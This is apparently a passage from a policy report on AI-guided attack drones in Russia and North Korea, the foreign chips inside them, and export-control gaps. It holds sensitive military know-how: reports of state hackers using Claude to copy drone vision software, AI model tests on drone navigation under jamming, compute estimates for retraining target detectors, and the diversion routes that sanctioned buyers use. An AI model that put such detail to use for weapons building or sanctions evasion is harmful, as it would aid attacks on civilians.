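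Footage from the internet has serious gaps. Armies mostly publish their successes, so vehicles that drones failed to find are missing. The videos also tend to be short and heavily compressed. Telling friend from enemy by appearance is even harder, because the Russian and Ukrainian armies both drive Soviet-designed tanks and troop carriers. The DronDoc software exempted Russian equipment from attack, but a rule that spared every tank of a type Russia uses would also spare many Ukrainian ones.

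A company whose drones have flown for years has better images for training its software. According to Bondar, ZALA Aero appears to have retrained the Lancet's neural networks on more and better images. One Lancet operator told an interviewer that near the end of an attack he can switch on an AI feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". Bondar connects the name with IRRA, ZALA's software for inspecting pipelines and other civilian sites, and concludes that the two use the same technology. The name alone is weak evidence, since Ira is also a common Russian woman's name, but the operator's description strengthens the case that the Lancet has a working target lock.

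ZALA made a more ambitious claim when it said that a Lancet had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, a difficult target. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage had doubts, because the Lancet's movements looked to them more like those of a human pilot than of a program.

Russian intelligence may be another source of software. Anthropic described a hacking group that had used Claude against Ukrainian and European targets. It linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers copied a complete software kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. They also took the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers. Anthropic did not say whether any of this reached a Russian weapons designer.

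Some proposals would control training data rather than chips because images of military targets are hard to obtain. Such controls would do little about footage already online or pictures an army takes itself.

Jamming is hard to reproduce in an office. In another of Anthropic's simulations, the models wrote software to fly a drone along a route in gusting wind. With clean satellite signals, all but one managed this, usually stopping within a metre or two of the destination. When the signal dropped out during the final approach, Claude Opus 5 typically ended 15 to 20 metres away, and Kimi K3 more than 100. Every model did badly when false signals slowly drew the drone off course, and none succeeded on the hardest route.

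Battlefield jamming changes as the other side adjusts its transmitters, so engineers need data from recent flights to know what a drone will face. Anthropic wrote that nothing replaces hardware testing for a system that must work reliably in battle. Russia can test over Ukraine every day, as it did with the Molniya flights over Zaporizhzhia from May to July 2026. Iran and North Korea have fewer chances to test against modern jamming unless they fight a war themselves, though a partner could share its results with them.

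### From garages to state factories

With the Molniya, Russia has turned cheap parts and simple software into a weapon that thousands of soldiers can use. Russians call the volunteers behind such projects the "people's" defence industry. Defence minister Andrei Belousov told war correspondents that he was fully satisfied with decentralised production, including "garage-level development and assembly". According to Bondar, the Molniya fits a recurring pattern in which the state pays to scale up a volunteer project only after it has worked in combat.

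The Molniya initially cost about $300, according to Bondar, who puts the Lancet at around $50,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. If each Molniya-2 had cost $300, the 2,200 would have cost about as much as 13 Lancets. Free software matters at this price because an Orin Nano kit, at Nvidia's list price of $249, would already nearly double the drone's cost.

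Volunteers also run many of the drone schools. Project Archangel, which the businessman Mikhail Filippov founded in 2022, has centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied parts of Ukraine. Its courses last two to three months, and its engineers also develop equipment. Pupils can test new systems at length and tell the engineers what fails. In August 2025 the project agreed to help the Kalashnikov group choose independent developers' drones for mass production.

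The defence ministry copied the model in August 2024 when it set up Rubicon, which it staffed partly from volunteer formations. Rubicon later worked alongside the main operator of the AI Molniyas. Its pilots fight, teach and travel between sections of the front to set up local schools, so when a software change helps one unit, the others can learn of it quickly.

Bondar concludes that training matters more to Russia's results than hardware alone. Her evidence comes largely from Russian government documents and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, which she checked against interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Volunteer groups use these channels to advertise and raise money, so successful projects are easier to find there than failures. Most of the hundreds of other garage projects she mentions did not get the state support that the Molniya did. Training is uneven, and some contract soldiers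 reach the front after only three weeks of training.

Skilled engineers are also scarce. Russia produced 3,048 AI specialists in 2022 and wants 15,500 a year by 2030, but many of its technology workers left after the invasion of Ukraine. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) argues that Russia overcame its weakness in advanced AI by investing heavily in narrower uses. That may explain the V2U, whose developer is unknown, but the first Molniyas came more from volunteers working with foam in their free time than from state investment.

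DronDoc may have been seeking state support in a different way. If its claims of official funding were true, it received the money before its software had flown, whereas the Molniya had to succeed at the front first. In either case, a coding model could not have replaced the soldiers, who would have had to test the drones against Ukrainian jamming and send the results back to the programmers.

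## North Korea: foreign parts, Russian help and drones with AI

The firmest evidence of foreign electronics in North Korean weapons comes from ballistic missiles, not drones. On 2 January 2024 a ballistic missile hit Kharkiv, Ukraine. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research (CAR) examined the wreckage eight days later and concluded that North Korea had made the missile. CAR's *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* (2024) identifies it as probably a KN-23 or KN-24, short-range types that North Korea first tested in 2019.

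CAR's director, Jonah Leff, later told the UN Security Council that CAR had identified the missile by features including its diameter, the mechanism that steers its thrust and the Korean characters on the remains, according to ABC News' *Research expert tells UN it has 'irrefutably' established missile debris in Ukraine*. Russia dismissed the accusations as "baseless", and North Korea called the meeting "an extremely brazen act".

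The team went back in late January and early February to record the electronics, most of which came from the navigation system. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) counts more than 290 electronic components of 50 different models, all foreign. They carried the marks of 26 companies in eight countries and territories. American companies accounted for 75 percent of the components, European companies for 16 percent and Asian companies for 9 percent. The count excludes the rocket motor and the body, which North Korea presumably made itself.

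Half of the components had readable date codes, and more than three quarters of those codes fell between 2021 and 2023. At least about 110 parts were therefore made 15 years or more after UN sanctions on North Korea began. CAR concluded from the newest codes that the missile was assembled no earlier than March 2023. That leaves at most ten months for North Korea to finish and ship it and for Russia to fire it.

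By April 2025, CAR had documented ten KN-23 or KN-24 missiles in Ukraine, some of them made in 2024, according to Hayes and CAR. American brands were on 48 percent of the components in the North Korean missiles in their sample. The fall from 75 percent may reflect different parts in later missiles, or only a different way of counting parts with no identifiable maker.

### From a European factory to wholesalers in China

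CAR has published part of the route for two components, though not for any in the Kharkiv missile. They came from the navigation systems of three other North Korean missiles, one documented in March 2024 and two that September. The same EU company, which CAR does not name, made both. The company checked its records and found that it had legally exported such parts in several consignments to a distributor in Hong Kong. It made one component in November 2017 and shipped it that December, and made the other in March 2021 and shipped it that April.

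The distributor's reported customers for the parts in the March missile were three wholesalers in China. One of them had taken part in trade shows for cross-border business with North Korea since at least 2009. North Korea's then leader, Kim Jong Il, had reportedly visited it in the mid-2000s. Another of the three was also a customer for the parts in the September missiles.

The documents trace the parts only as far as the wholesalers. CAR names the February 11 Factory, part of North Korea's Ryongsong Machine Complex, as the place where the parts went into missiles, but nobody has published a record of a sale across the border into North Korea. The parts may have passed through other intermediaries in China before that. CAR found no sign that the Chinese or Hong Kong authorities knew of the transactions.

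The paperwork listed the wholesalers as end users. Wholesalers resell what they buy, so someone should have asked who the next buyer was. The wholesaler with the trade-show history was also fairly easy to check, since CAR could establish its ties to North Korea from outside. The European company had little chance of finding those ties if it saw only an order from Hong Kong. A trader can register a company there without an office or a resident owner, and so can easily replace one that has attracted attention.

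### The drones that state media describe

No investigator has published a teardown of a North Korean attack drone. Outsiders rely on photographs and statements from KCNA, the state news agency, and on satellite images and intelligence agencies.

North Korea first showed its loitering munitions in a test on 24 August 2024. Photographs described by The Washington Times (2024) show one drone diving on to an armoured vehicle, perhaps a mock-up of a South Korean tank, and another unfolding its wings after launch from a portable tube. The Truth International relayed a KCNA report that the drones had followed preset routes, then identified and destroyed their targets, and that the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, wanted to introduce AI into drone development. By mid-November Kim had ordered mass production, according to DW's *North Korea orders mass production of suicide drones* (2024).

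In March 2025, state media first described the drones as already having AI. *Kim Jong Un oversees tests of AI suicide drones* (Sobhan, 2025) relays KCNA's 27 March report that Kim had watched tests of reconnaissance drones and AI-equipped attack drones. KCNA said the attack drones were for "various tactical attack missions" (quoted in IET's *North Korea's Kim Jong Un oversees testing of AI-powered suicide attack drones*), a phrase that doesn't explain what the AI did.

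In another test on 18 September 2025, Kumsong-series drones struck mock American military vehicles. Some of the drones may have been AI-powered, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea tests new suicide drone weapons, some possibly AI-powered*. The Standard's *North Korea's Kim oversees drone test, orders AI development* reports that Kim praised the results and ordered rapid development of the "newly-introduced" AI technology.

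On 29 October 2026, Kim visited an exhibition at the coastal resort of Wonsan-Kalma. South Korea's Unification Ministry said it was North Korea's first devoted entirely to drones, according to ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026). Photographs showed racks of small attack drones, loitering munitions similar to the American Switchblade 600, and what analysts described as a tailless stealth drone. Kim said high-level AI in unmanned weapons should be a top priority, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026).

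Kim's statements suggest that development is at an early stage. State media announced drones with AI in March 2025, but six months later Kim was still ordering the development of AI, and in October 2026 he still described it as a priority. According to the South Korean newspaper Financial News, South Korea's intelligence service told lawmakers on the day of the exhibition that the North had set up a new body to lead its work on military AI. The new body may be meant to expand a successful programme or to speed up a slow one.

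### What outsiders could confirm

The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* describes two of North Korea's drone types as modelled on Russia's Lancet and Israel's Harop, a loitering munition with a delta wing. North Korea released unblurred footage of them hitting mock-up vehicles for the first time. Militarnyi's *North Korea Unveils New UAV Resembling nEUROn and X-47B* (2026) reports that the country has shown large-scale production of the Harop-like drone, but that the stealth drone's specifications and purpose remain unknown.

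North Korea's largest drones, the Saebyeol-4 and Saebyeol-9, closely resemble the American Global Hawk and Reaper, but CSIS's *North Korean UAVs at Panghyon*, which draws on a satellite image from February 2026, judges that they carry less advanced equipment. The small attack drones may have the same weakness. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo questioned whether the drones in the October exhibition were good enough for combat. It also noted that South Korea's armed forces had held their own drone show the month before, so the North had a reason to put on an impressive display.

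Like the Lancet videos, the films of the tests do not show who or what picked the target, and a drone could have hit a parked mock-up by flying to its coordinates. KCNA said that in August 2024 the drones flew preset routes and then "identified" their targets, which could equally mean that a person spotted them on a screen or that machine vision did. A more convincing test would use moving vehicles in places the crew did not know in advance, with decoys among them and no radio link. Outsiders would also need the raw recordings, including those of misses.

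The evidence about North Korea's computing hardware comes from civilian research. The country has worked on AI since the 1990s and released a program called Eunbyul in 1998. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) warns that secrecy and sanctions make its present abilities extremely hard to judge. Parameter's *North Korea Uses NVIDIA GPUs to Advance AI Research* reports that the INSS, a South Korean research institute, found that North Korean researchers had used Nvidia gaming cards in their experiments. The article lists one card as the "GeForce RTX 2700", which Nvidia never sold, so it is probably the RTX 2070, released in 2018.

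That card draws about 175 watts, too much for a small attack drone, but on the ground it could train a detector. Nvidia rates it at about 7.5 trillion operations per second. At an eighth of that speed, the card would need about seven hours for the 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations that adapt a downloaded detector to new objects. A country that can get a few old gaming cards therefore has enough computing power for the job. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) reports that North Korea may be acquiring more advanced cards illicitly, but links them to cybercrime, not drones.

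North Korea's drones very likely contain foreign chips, since the country does not seem to make its own for weapons, but nobody has found one in them. It is unknown whether the "AI" drones carry an Nvidia Jetson, a cheaper Chinese processor or no computer for machine vision.

### What Russia has received and what it may have given

What Russia receives is easier to document, because the weapons are used in Ukraine. Hayes and CAR cite an open-source count of at least 64 munitions shipments from North Korea to Russia between September 2023 and March 2025. ISDP (2026), a Swedish research institute, notes that a 2024 treaty commits each country to help "without delay" if the other is attacked. South Korean intelligence estimates that North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to Russia since October 2024. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, says that about 15,000 North Korean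 soldiers fought in Russia's Kursk region.

War on the Rocks lists weapons, technology, oil and currency among what North Korea got in return. A guest commentary for RUSI adds that the 2024 agreement brought newer computer-controlled machine tools to North Korean arms factories. Such tools could help make engines and airframes for drones as well as missiles, but they would not supply chips. Neither account describes a shipment of drone parts or drawings.

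Claims that Russia has passed on drone designs rest mostly on how similar the drones look. After the August 2024 test, experts suggested that Iran might have stolen the Harop-like design from Israel and given it to Russia, which might then have given it to North Korea. They offered no document or part that would confirm any of these steps. The Lancet's shape has been public since 2019, so engineers could copy its wings from photographs. On 30 October 2026 the Russian news site Lenta.ru called one of the exhibits a copy of the Lancet, but that does not show who made the drawings.

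North Korea showed its first loitering munitions in August 2024, about two months before its troops began to arrive in Russia. Lessons from Kursk, a common explanation for the drones, therefore cannot have inspired the first ones, but may have shaped later ones.

*Countering North Korea's Growing Drone Threat*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, predicts that North Korea will copy the Shahed-136 and the Lancet because the country has often reverse-engineered Soviet and Russian weapons. A Shahed with a range of 650 to 1,500 km could reach all of South Korea and Tokyo. The forecast is sensible, and Russia has the factories and experience to help. However, Iran's transfer of the Shahed to Russia left leaked contracts, sanctions notices and wreckage of drones made in both countries, and no comparable evidence of a Russian transfer to North Korea has come to light.

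North Korea has probably already gained combat experience from the troops it sent to fight for Russia. South Korean intelligence says the troops learned about drones, electronic warfare and fighting with several kinds of forces at once. Experts told the Associated Press that the soldiers had likely gained valuable expertise from the Russians. Drones cause 70 to 80 percent of casualties on both sides in Ukraine, according to War on the Rocks, so soldiers who spent months at the front almost certainly learned how drones work.

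There are signs of this in training at home. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, May 19, 2026* (2026) reports that Kim attended an army exercise in March 2026 that made significant use of small one-way attack drones. It suggests he may want to train dedicated operators and perhaps form drone units within existing brigades. It describes the tactics in recent exercises as rudimentary and questions how far the army can move away from massed firepower. Officers can pick up some of these ideas from public videos, so veterans of Kursk did not necessarily design the exercise.

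### How weapons spread between sanctioned states

Russia gets foreign chips inside KN-23 missiles without having to buy the chips itself. If the ten missiles that CAR examined each had about as many components as the one in Kharkiv, they brought some 2,900 foreign parts into Russia's war. Those parts would appear in trade statistics as sales to Hong Kong or China, and neither customs data on exports to Russia nor a check on Russian buyers would reveal them.

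Export controls act on the first sales of a chip, when the seller, the bank or the shipper may be in a country that enforces them. Once the chip is inside a missile in North Korea, no official on either side of the Russian border has a reason to stop it. ISDP recommends intercepting traffic between the North Korean port of Rajin and the Russian port of Vostochny, which would be difficult because the two countries are neighbours and the ships do not have to call anywhere else. Russia can also obstruct monitoring, as it did in March 2024 when it vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that had tracked violations of the sanctions on North Korea.

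The value of such transfers depends on whether the partner receives finished weapons or a design. Finished weapons run out, so the recipient depends on further deliveries. With a design, it can keep building the weapon, as Russia has with the Shahed, although it must still find parts for every copy. Armed groups usually have much less industry than states, and the Houthis in Yemen have relied on Iran for drones and missiles.

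North Korea has been a seller as well as a buyer. In 2021 Chan Han Choi, a South Korean-born Australian, pleaded guilty to sanctions offences that included trying to broker a sale of missiles and missile parts between North Korea and Indonesia. If North Korea's cheap attack drones work, it could offer those too, and the buyer would get the foreign chips inside them without dealing with a chip distributor.

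AI software is even easier to pass on, because a trained detector is a small file. The closest documented case of AI hardware moving between sanctioned states is the MS001, the Shahed with an Nvidia computer that Iran probably built and Russia used. No public evidence shows that Russia has given North Korea or the Houthis a drone that selects its own targets. If Russia handed over the Molniya's software, North Korean engineers would still have to retrain it for their own targets. The mock targets in North Korea's October 2026 demonstration resembled South Korean howitzers, American tanks and radar vehicles.

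## The Common High Priority List and control by end use

Most of the electronics in Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons were ordinary goods when the manufacturer first sold them, and few control lists named them. The industry sells roughly a trillion chips a year, far more than licensing offices could check. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments therefore restricted sales to Russia rather than requiring a licence for every such chip, whoever the buyer was. They used the Common High Priority List (CHPL) to tell exporters which goods Russian buyers would try to get through other countries.

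### Fifty tariff lines in four tiers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, drew up the list with the EU, Japan and the UK. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) identifies 50 kinds of goods by six-digit customs codes. Nearly all countries use the same codes, so an exporter in Germany and a customs officer in Kazakhstan can look up the same number.

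| Tier | Lines | Main goods | Why they are on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Processors, memory, amplifiers and other integrated circuits | Precision weapons need them, Russia does not make enough, and few companies do |
| 2 | 5 | Data radios and network equipment, radio-navigation devices, capacitors | Russia may make some but prefers Western ones |
| 3.A | 16 | Computer processing units, power converters, cameras, antennas, diodes, transistors | Found in Russian weapons, with more suppliers to choose from |
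| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, aircraft and drone parts, sights, navigation instruments | Mechanical and other parts of weapons |
| 4.A | 11 | Chip-making machines, printed circuits, test instruments | Used to make and check electronics |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Used to make weapons |

The lines are so broad that the first line of Tier 1 covers both the controller in a washing machine and the processor in a missile. A complete Jetson computer probably counts as a processing unit in Tier 3.A, but customs may class a bare module as a computer part, and the list has no line for computer parts. It also omits piston engines, jet engines, electric motors and batteries. It therefore doesn't cover the Chinese copies of the Limbach engine in Russian drones or the V2U's motor, although other rules may restrict them. Germany, for example, has its own ban on exporting certain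 drone engines to some countries.

The CHPL is a warning to exporters and does not itself require a licence or create an offence. Some goods in its 50 lines already need a licence for many destinations, while others are classed as EAR99 and usually need none. The list does not prohibit a company from shipping a listed diode to Kazakhstan without asking questions. But if the diode then goes to Russia, the company may have broken sanctions or US export rules, and it will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the risk.

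According to Hayes, checking buyers thoroughly costs too much for a firm that sells small quantities of cheap parts to many customers, but the prospect of prosecution over a low-value shipment is meant to outweigh the profit. Regulators can also challenge a shipment at the border and may let the exporter withdraw it.

According to Hayes, UK authorities have gone further and ask exporters to prove that they checked, under threat of prosecution for breaching the Russia sanctions. He calls this a back-door route to enforcement, because Parliament has not made it an offence to fail to prevent diversion, and an exporter without reasonable grounds for suspicion may have a defence. Since March 2024, the EU has legally required exporters of goods on the list to forbid resale to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries.

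### A test against three weapons

In what it called a preliminary assessment, Conflict Armament Research compared the list with the components it had documented in Shahed-136-type drones, the Kh-69 cruise missile and the North Korean KN-23 or KN-24 missile. Less than 10 percent of the components in the sample fell outside the list. Tier 1 alone covered more than 25 percent of the Shahed components and about 40 percent of those in the Kh-69.

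The list was likely to score well on wreckage from Ukraine, because BIS gave priority to goods that had turned up in such wreckage. The test therefore partly checks the list against its own sources. Broad lines such as "electronic integrated circuits" also make it easy to score well. The North Korean result is more informative, because the first North Korean missile that CAR examined struck in January 2024, too late to have influenced the list much. Counting components also hides the largest gap, because an engine adds only one to the total although the drone cannot fly without it.

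In the first part of the joint study, CAR concludes that the list accurately covers most of the components. In the second, Hayes calls the range of goods "poorly targeted" because it includes many that nobody wants for weapons. Both can be right, because a list can include nearly everything in a drone and still leave an exporter with thousands of harmless orders for each suspicious one.

### Why the parts kept coming

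Ukrainian forces shot down a jet-powered Geran-4 over the Kyiv region on 12 August 2026. Twelve of its foreign components had readable production dates, all after the invasion: two were made in 2024, three in 2025 and seven in 2026. Yurchenko (2026), in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*, reported these dates from a Ukrainian military intelligence document. The components included a microcontroller from the Swiss-based company STMicroelectronics, dated early February 2026, which would fall in Tier 1, and a diode from the American company Vishay, made later that month, which would fall in Tier 3.A. The newest, a timing chip with markings matching those of the American company CTS, was made in March, less than six months before the drone was shot down.

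The Kyiv Independent and its partners sent the makers pictures of the parts. STMicroelectronics said it no longer operated in Russia and had a compliance programme, Vishay said it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022, and CTS did not reply. None of them said whether the parts were genuine, so some could be counterfeit.

This is partly because the governments behind the list do not include all the countries that make these goods. Hayes thinks that many or even most of the simpler items on the list come from elsewhere. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that Chinese components made up 65 percent of the foreign electronics in the Geran-2 by May 2026. Warnings to European exporters do not affect Chinese factories that sell their own capacitors.

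China also supplies finished assemblies that contain Western chips. Shumlianskyi reports that a Chinese manufacturer uses some Western-made components in the Geran-4 and Geran-5 flight computers it builds specifically for the Alabuga factory. A circuit-board maker can bring the Western chips into China as an ordinary purchase. Only the finished computer crosses into Russia, and customs may record it under a different tariff line from the chips.

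Manufacturers also lose track of their products after the first sale, and many parts have no serial numbers, as the manufacturer of a relay in a North Korean missile told CAR. Hayes adds that the manufacturer often has information that could expose a suspicious order, but the distributor who receives the order usually does not.

Different governments also sanction different companies. After 2022 the Russian oscillator maker Morion began routing goods from Europe, North America and Asia through a company in China. When Hayes and CAR published their study in September 2025, the United States had sanctioned this intermediary but the EU had not. A European exporter who checked only the EU list would not have found the buyer on it.

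### What the missile regime covers

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal understanding dating from 1987, imposes no legal obligation on its members, though it might seem the natural tool for controlling a drone that flies like a cruise missile. It is one of four arrangements behind most national control lists. The others are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods.

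The Missile Technology Control Regime divides goods into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of these. Category II covers long-range systems with smaller payloads, as well as associated equipment and materials, and members decide for themselves whether to allow a sale. The Shahed-136 has more than six times the Category I range, but it falls in Category II because its warhead weighs only 54 kg, about a ninth of the Category I payload.

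Its components are mostly ordinary electronics and do not belong in either. Hayes reports that, on preliminary analysis, very few components in the drones CAR examined met the MTCR's threshold. The few that did could still move around Europe without a licence or under a general one if they were Category II goods. A buyer can exploit this by setting up a front company inside Europe and exporting from there, which officials have worried about since the late 1990s.

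Hayes does not think widening the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) would help. Its members decide by consensus, and Russia has been one of them since 1995. China never joined, although it said it would restrict missile exports in line with the regime. Some governments have recently loosened the rules on large drones by reinterpreting Category I on their own. Hayes still credits the MTCR with largely achieving its original aim of limiting the spread of systems for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

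A control can also fail because sellers do not tell buyers about it. Since the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, the UK has required a licence to send aircraft parts to Iran, including engines, navigation equipment and drone parts. The entry on the British control list applies only to Iran, so companies that do not trade with Iran often ignore it and leave it out of their product records, which is legal. A foreign customer who buys the part then has no way to see that the UK controls it, and can plausibly plead ignorance after selling it on to Iran.

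### What the exporter has to know

Catch-all controls depend on the buyer's intended use, and the European and American versions differ a good deal in reach. Hayes proposes a third.

| | EU dual-use regulation, Article 4 | US export rules, section 744.3 | Hayes's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Unlisted only | Anything under US export rules, listed or not | Listed and unlisted |
| Forbidden use | Weapons of mass destruction, military use in a country under an arms embargo, or parts for military goods that left the EU without permission | Certain missiles and drones | Whatever the government specifies, starting with drones |
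| Destinations | For military use, embargoed countries | 22 countries | All, or those the government chooses |
| Exporter's knowledge | Knows, or the authorities have said so | Knows or has reason to know, or the authorities have said so | The same as the US rule, with "reason to suspect" |

CAR objects that the EU rule depends mainly on where the buyer is, whereas diversion usually begins with a lawful buyer whose stated use later turns out to be false. The rule's legal definition of an arms embargo also leaves out the EU's embargo on China, because governments imposed it before the EU replaced the European Economic Community. A European firm that knew its chips were going to a Chinese arms factory would therefore not need a licence on that ground, though separate sanctions would apply if it knew the chips would go on to Russia.

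The American rule names drones directly and covers EAR99 goods, but Hayes counts only two of the rule's 22 countries among those the CHPL is concerned with.

Hayes's proposal would add to the existing controls, mainly by making it harder for exporters to plead ignorance. In the North Korean case, the paperwork for the European company's parts named Chinese wholesalers as the end users. The exporter could say under the present EU rule that it knew of no forbidden use, but a "reason to suspect" standard would let an official ask why it had accepted a wholesaler as an end user. The CHPL would help too, because a listed part going to an implausible end user is a stronger reason for suspicion than either fact alone. The proposal would also give a clear legal basis to the pressure that British officials already apply.

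Hayes thinks the UK could adopt such a control fairly easily but that the EU would find it harder, partly because of how it defines arms embargoes. He admits that the control would not affect components made outside the participating countries, which he calls a significant and growing problem. Companies would also need to learn that the rule exists. Violations would be hard to prove, because a prosecutor would have to show what a sales clerk should have suspected about an order for a few hundred capacitors.

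### Distributors as the control point

CAR's sample of parts from Ukraine includes components from about 300 manufacturers, but its more than 1,500 trace requests led repeatedly to a few large distributors. Checks at these distributors could therefore cover many manufacturers' products at once, and Hayes and CAR argue that distributors share the responsibility to prevent diversion. They also found that most intermediaries further along the chain were local distributors and online shops seeking a profit, with no direct link to the Russian, Iranian or North Korean authorities.

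Tracing parts to large distributors does not by itself show that they are careless, because they sell so many of the world's chips that almost any collection of chips would lead back to them. That would require comparing each distributor's share of the traced parts with its share of ordinary sales, and CAR has not published the distributors' names.

Checks are weak because small orders may not earn enough to pay for them. Suppose a distributor earns $100 on a new customer's $400 order. If checking the customer takes two hours at $60 an hour, the distributor loses $20 on the sale. If the customer places the same order every month for a year, the distributor earns $1,200 and the check is worth making. Checking is therefore least profitable for new customers who order once, and front companies often look like such customers. A distributor can reduce the cost by holding back only CHPL goods ordered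 by new customers in the countries that feature most in diversion cases, but it will lose some honest business to competitors that don't.

Some manufacturers have tried to bind their distributors by contract. IO+'s *European tech supply chain loopholes are powering Russian drones* (2026), an AI-written summary of an investigation led by the Belgian newspaper De Tijd, reports that the German chipmaker Infineon put "No Russia" clauses in its distribution agreements. The sensor maker ams-OSRAM forbids military use of its products. An Austrian motion sensor made in 2024 still went to a company in Hong Kong that July and ended up in a Russian drone. A clause can bind the next buyer only if the distributor also writes it into that sale, and someone has to be willing to sue if a company in Hong Kong ignores it.

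### Enforcement in 2026

The CHPL relies on the fear of prosecution, so its strength depends on how often governments prosecute. BIS has fined six companies over exports to Russia since January 2025, according to a count by the law firm Gibson Dunn cited in YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). The fines totaled $5.6 million, and two of the cases also involved China. In the same period, BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million over exports to China, 45 times the total for the Russia cases.

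BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau's penalties rose more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025. The two accounts are compatible if most of the increase came from China cases, such as a $95 million fine on the software company Cadence. In February 2025, the US Justice Department disbanded Task Force KleptoCapture, the unit that prosecuted breaches of the Russia sanctions.

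BIS can also put foreign buyers on its Entity List, which bars American exporters from supplying them without a licence. The list matters for diversion because new trading companies keep replacing the ones that governments have identified. According to YAC News, BIS added nobody for more than a year, until it listed seven companies on 25 November 2026 for allegedly diverting advanced computing chips. In June, BIS had told journalists that it used the Entity List and its other tools every day.

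On 10 July 2026 BIS announced that it was easing export controls for the United Arab Emirates, which often appears in diversion cases, and would significantly upgrade the country's status under US rules. An intermediary in the Emirates handled payments for the Shahed deal between Iran and Russia, and some of the Nvidia goods in Yle's customs data passed through the country. Three months before the announcement, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner Vladyslav Vlasiuk had singled out the Emirates when he asked countries that ignore supplies to Russia's arms industry to reconsider. He said investigators had found Russian Kometa antennas in Iranian drones intercepted in Cyprus. Easier trade with the Emirates need not increase diversion if the country polices re-exports strictly, but American officials will see fewer of the sales in advance.

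### Did Dutch parts disappear?

Ukraine's pressure on one manufacturer appears to have worked. Vlasiuk told journalists in April 2026 that a study of Shaheds used against western Ukraine in late March had found no components from the Dutch chipmaker NXP. He expressed "restrained optimism" that Russia had stopped receiving them, according to Kyiv Post's *Sanctions Envoy* (2026). Ukraine had spent three years compiling shortlists of the main manufacturers, pressing them and their governments, and giving them serial numbers to trace. Vlasiuk said companies that took this seriously got results.

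Later finds fit his claim. He named six places of origin for parts made in 2025 and found in drones that attacked in late April, and the Netherlands was not among them, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *New foreign-made components discovered in Russian drones* (2026). Shumlianskyi's counts for a Geran-4 from August and a Geran-5 from September, which together had 213 foreign components, also include no Dutch parts. As recently as October 2025, President Zelenskyy had named the Netherlands as one source of the parts used in a single large attack, UNITED24 Media reported.

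It is less certain that the pressure was the cause. All the counts come from Ukraine, and Vlasiuk ran the campaign that he credits. Russian factories have also been destroying markings, so some of the unidentified parts could be NXP chips. Even if the chips have gone, this may have done Russia little harm. STMicroelectronics also makes microcontrollers, and the August Geran-4 contained one that was six months old. Russian engineers may have had to rewrite some software and test a new board, which takes time, but Russia kept using the drones.

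The evidence from other weapons is similarly mixed. UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government funds, compared a drone from February 2025 with one from 2026 and found Chinese substitutes for some of the simpler Western parts. Vlasiuk has said that Iskander ballistic missiles made in 2025 had fewer European and American components than those made in 2022, and more Russian and Belarusian ones. He considered the local chips poor but saw no effect on the missiles' performance. That September, Livingstone (2026) reported in *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* that such missiles still contained dozens of American and European components.

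Pressure works least well on Chinese suppliers. Vlasiuk gave the example of a hundred companies that make servo drives, of which ninety sell to the world market and ten sell to Russia. Sanctions cost those ten some foreign business, but they can keep supplying Russia because they depend on the Russian market.

### The lawsuits in Texas

On 10 December 2025, Ukrainian civilians filed five lawsuits in Dallas against the chipmakers Texas Instruments, Intel and AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics, owned by Berkshire Hathaway. Curriden (2025) reported in The Texas Lawbook that one of the complaints concerned an attack on a large children's hospital. The plaintiffs say that the companies sold to third parties they knew, or should have known, were supplying Russia. They also accuse the companies of "willful ignorance" and of failing to screen distributors properly.

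The companies moved the suits to federal court, where Judge Sidney Fitzwater is hearing them as one case. The plaintiffs first asked to return to state court but dropped the request in February 2026. One of their lawyers, Mikal Watts, said they had learned that the US government had told Texas Instruments, Intel and AMD that their practices did not comply with export law, according to *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court* (Curriden, 2026). He declined to describe the evidence. If it exists, it would be important, because a company that had received such a warning could hardly say it had no reason for suspicion.

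On 19 May the companies asked Fitzwater to dismiss the case on three grounds (Curriden 2026, *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*). The most difficult for the plaintiffs is causation. Tom Melsheimer, for Texas Instruments, said the plaintiffs had to show that the chips in the particular missiles came from these companies and got there through misconduct. The plaintiffs state in their complaint that Russian weapons contain chips from many manufacturers, which he said undermined their case. Intel's lawyer argued that export control is a federal matter and that a Texas negligence claim conflicts with federal law. The companies also said that the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline.

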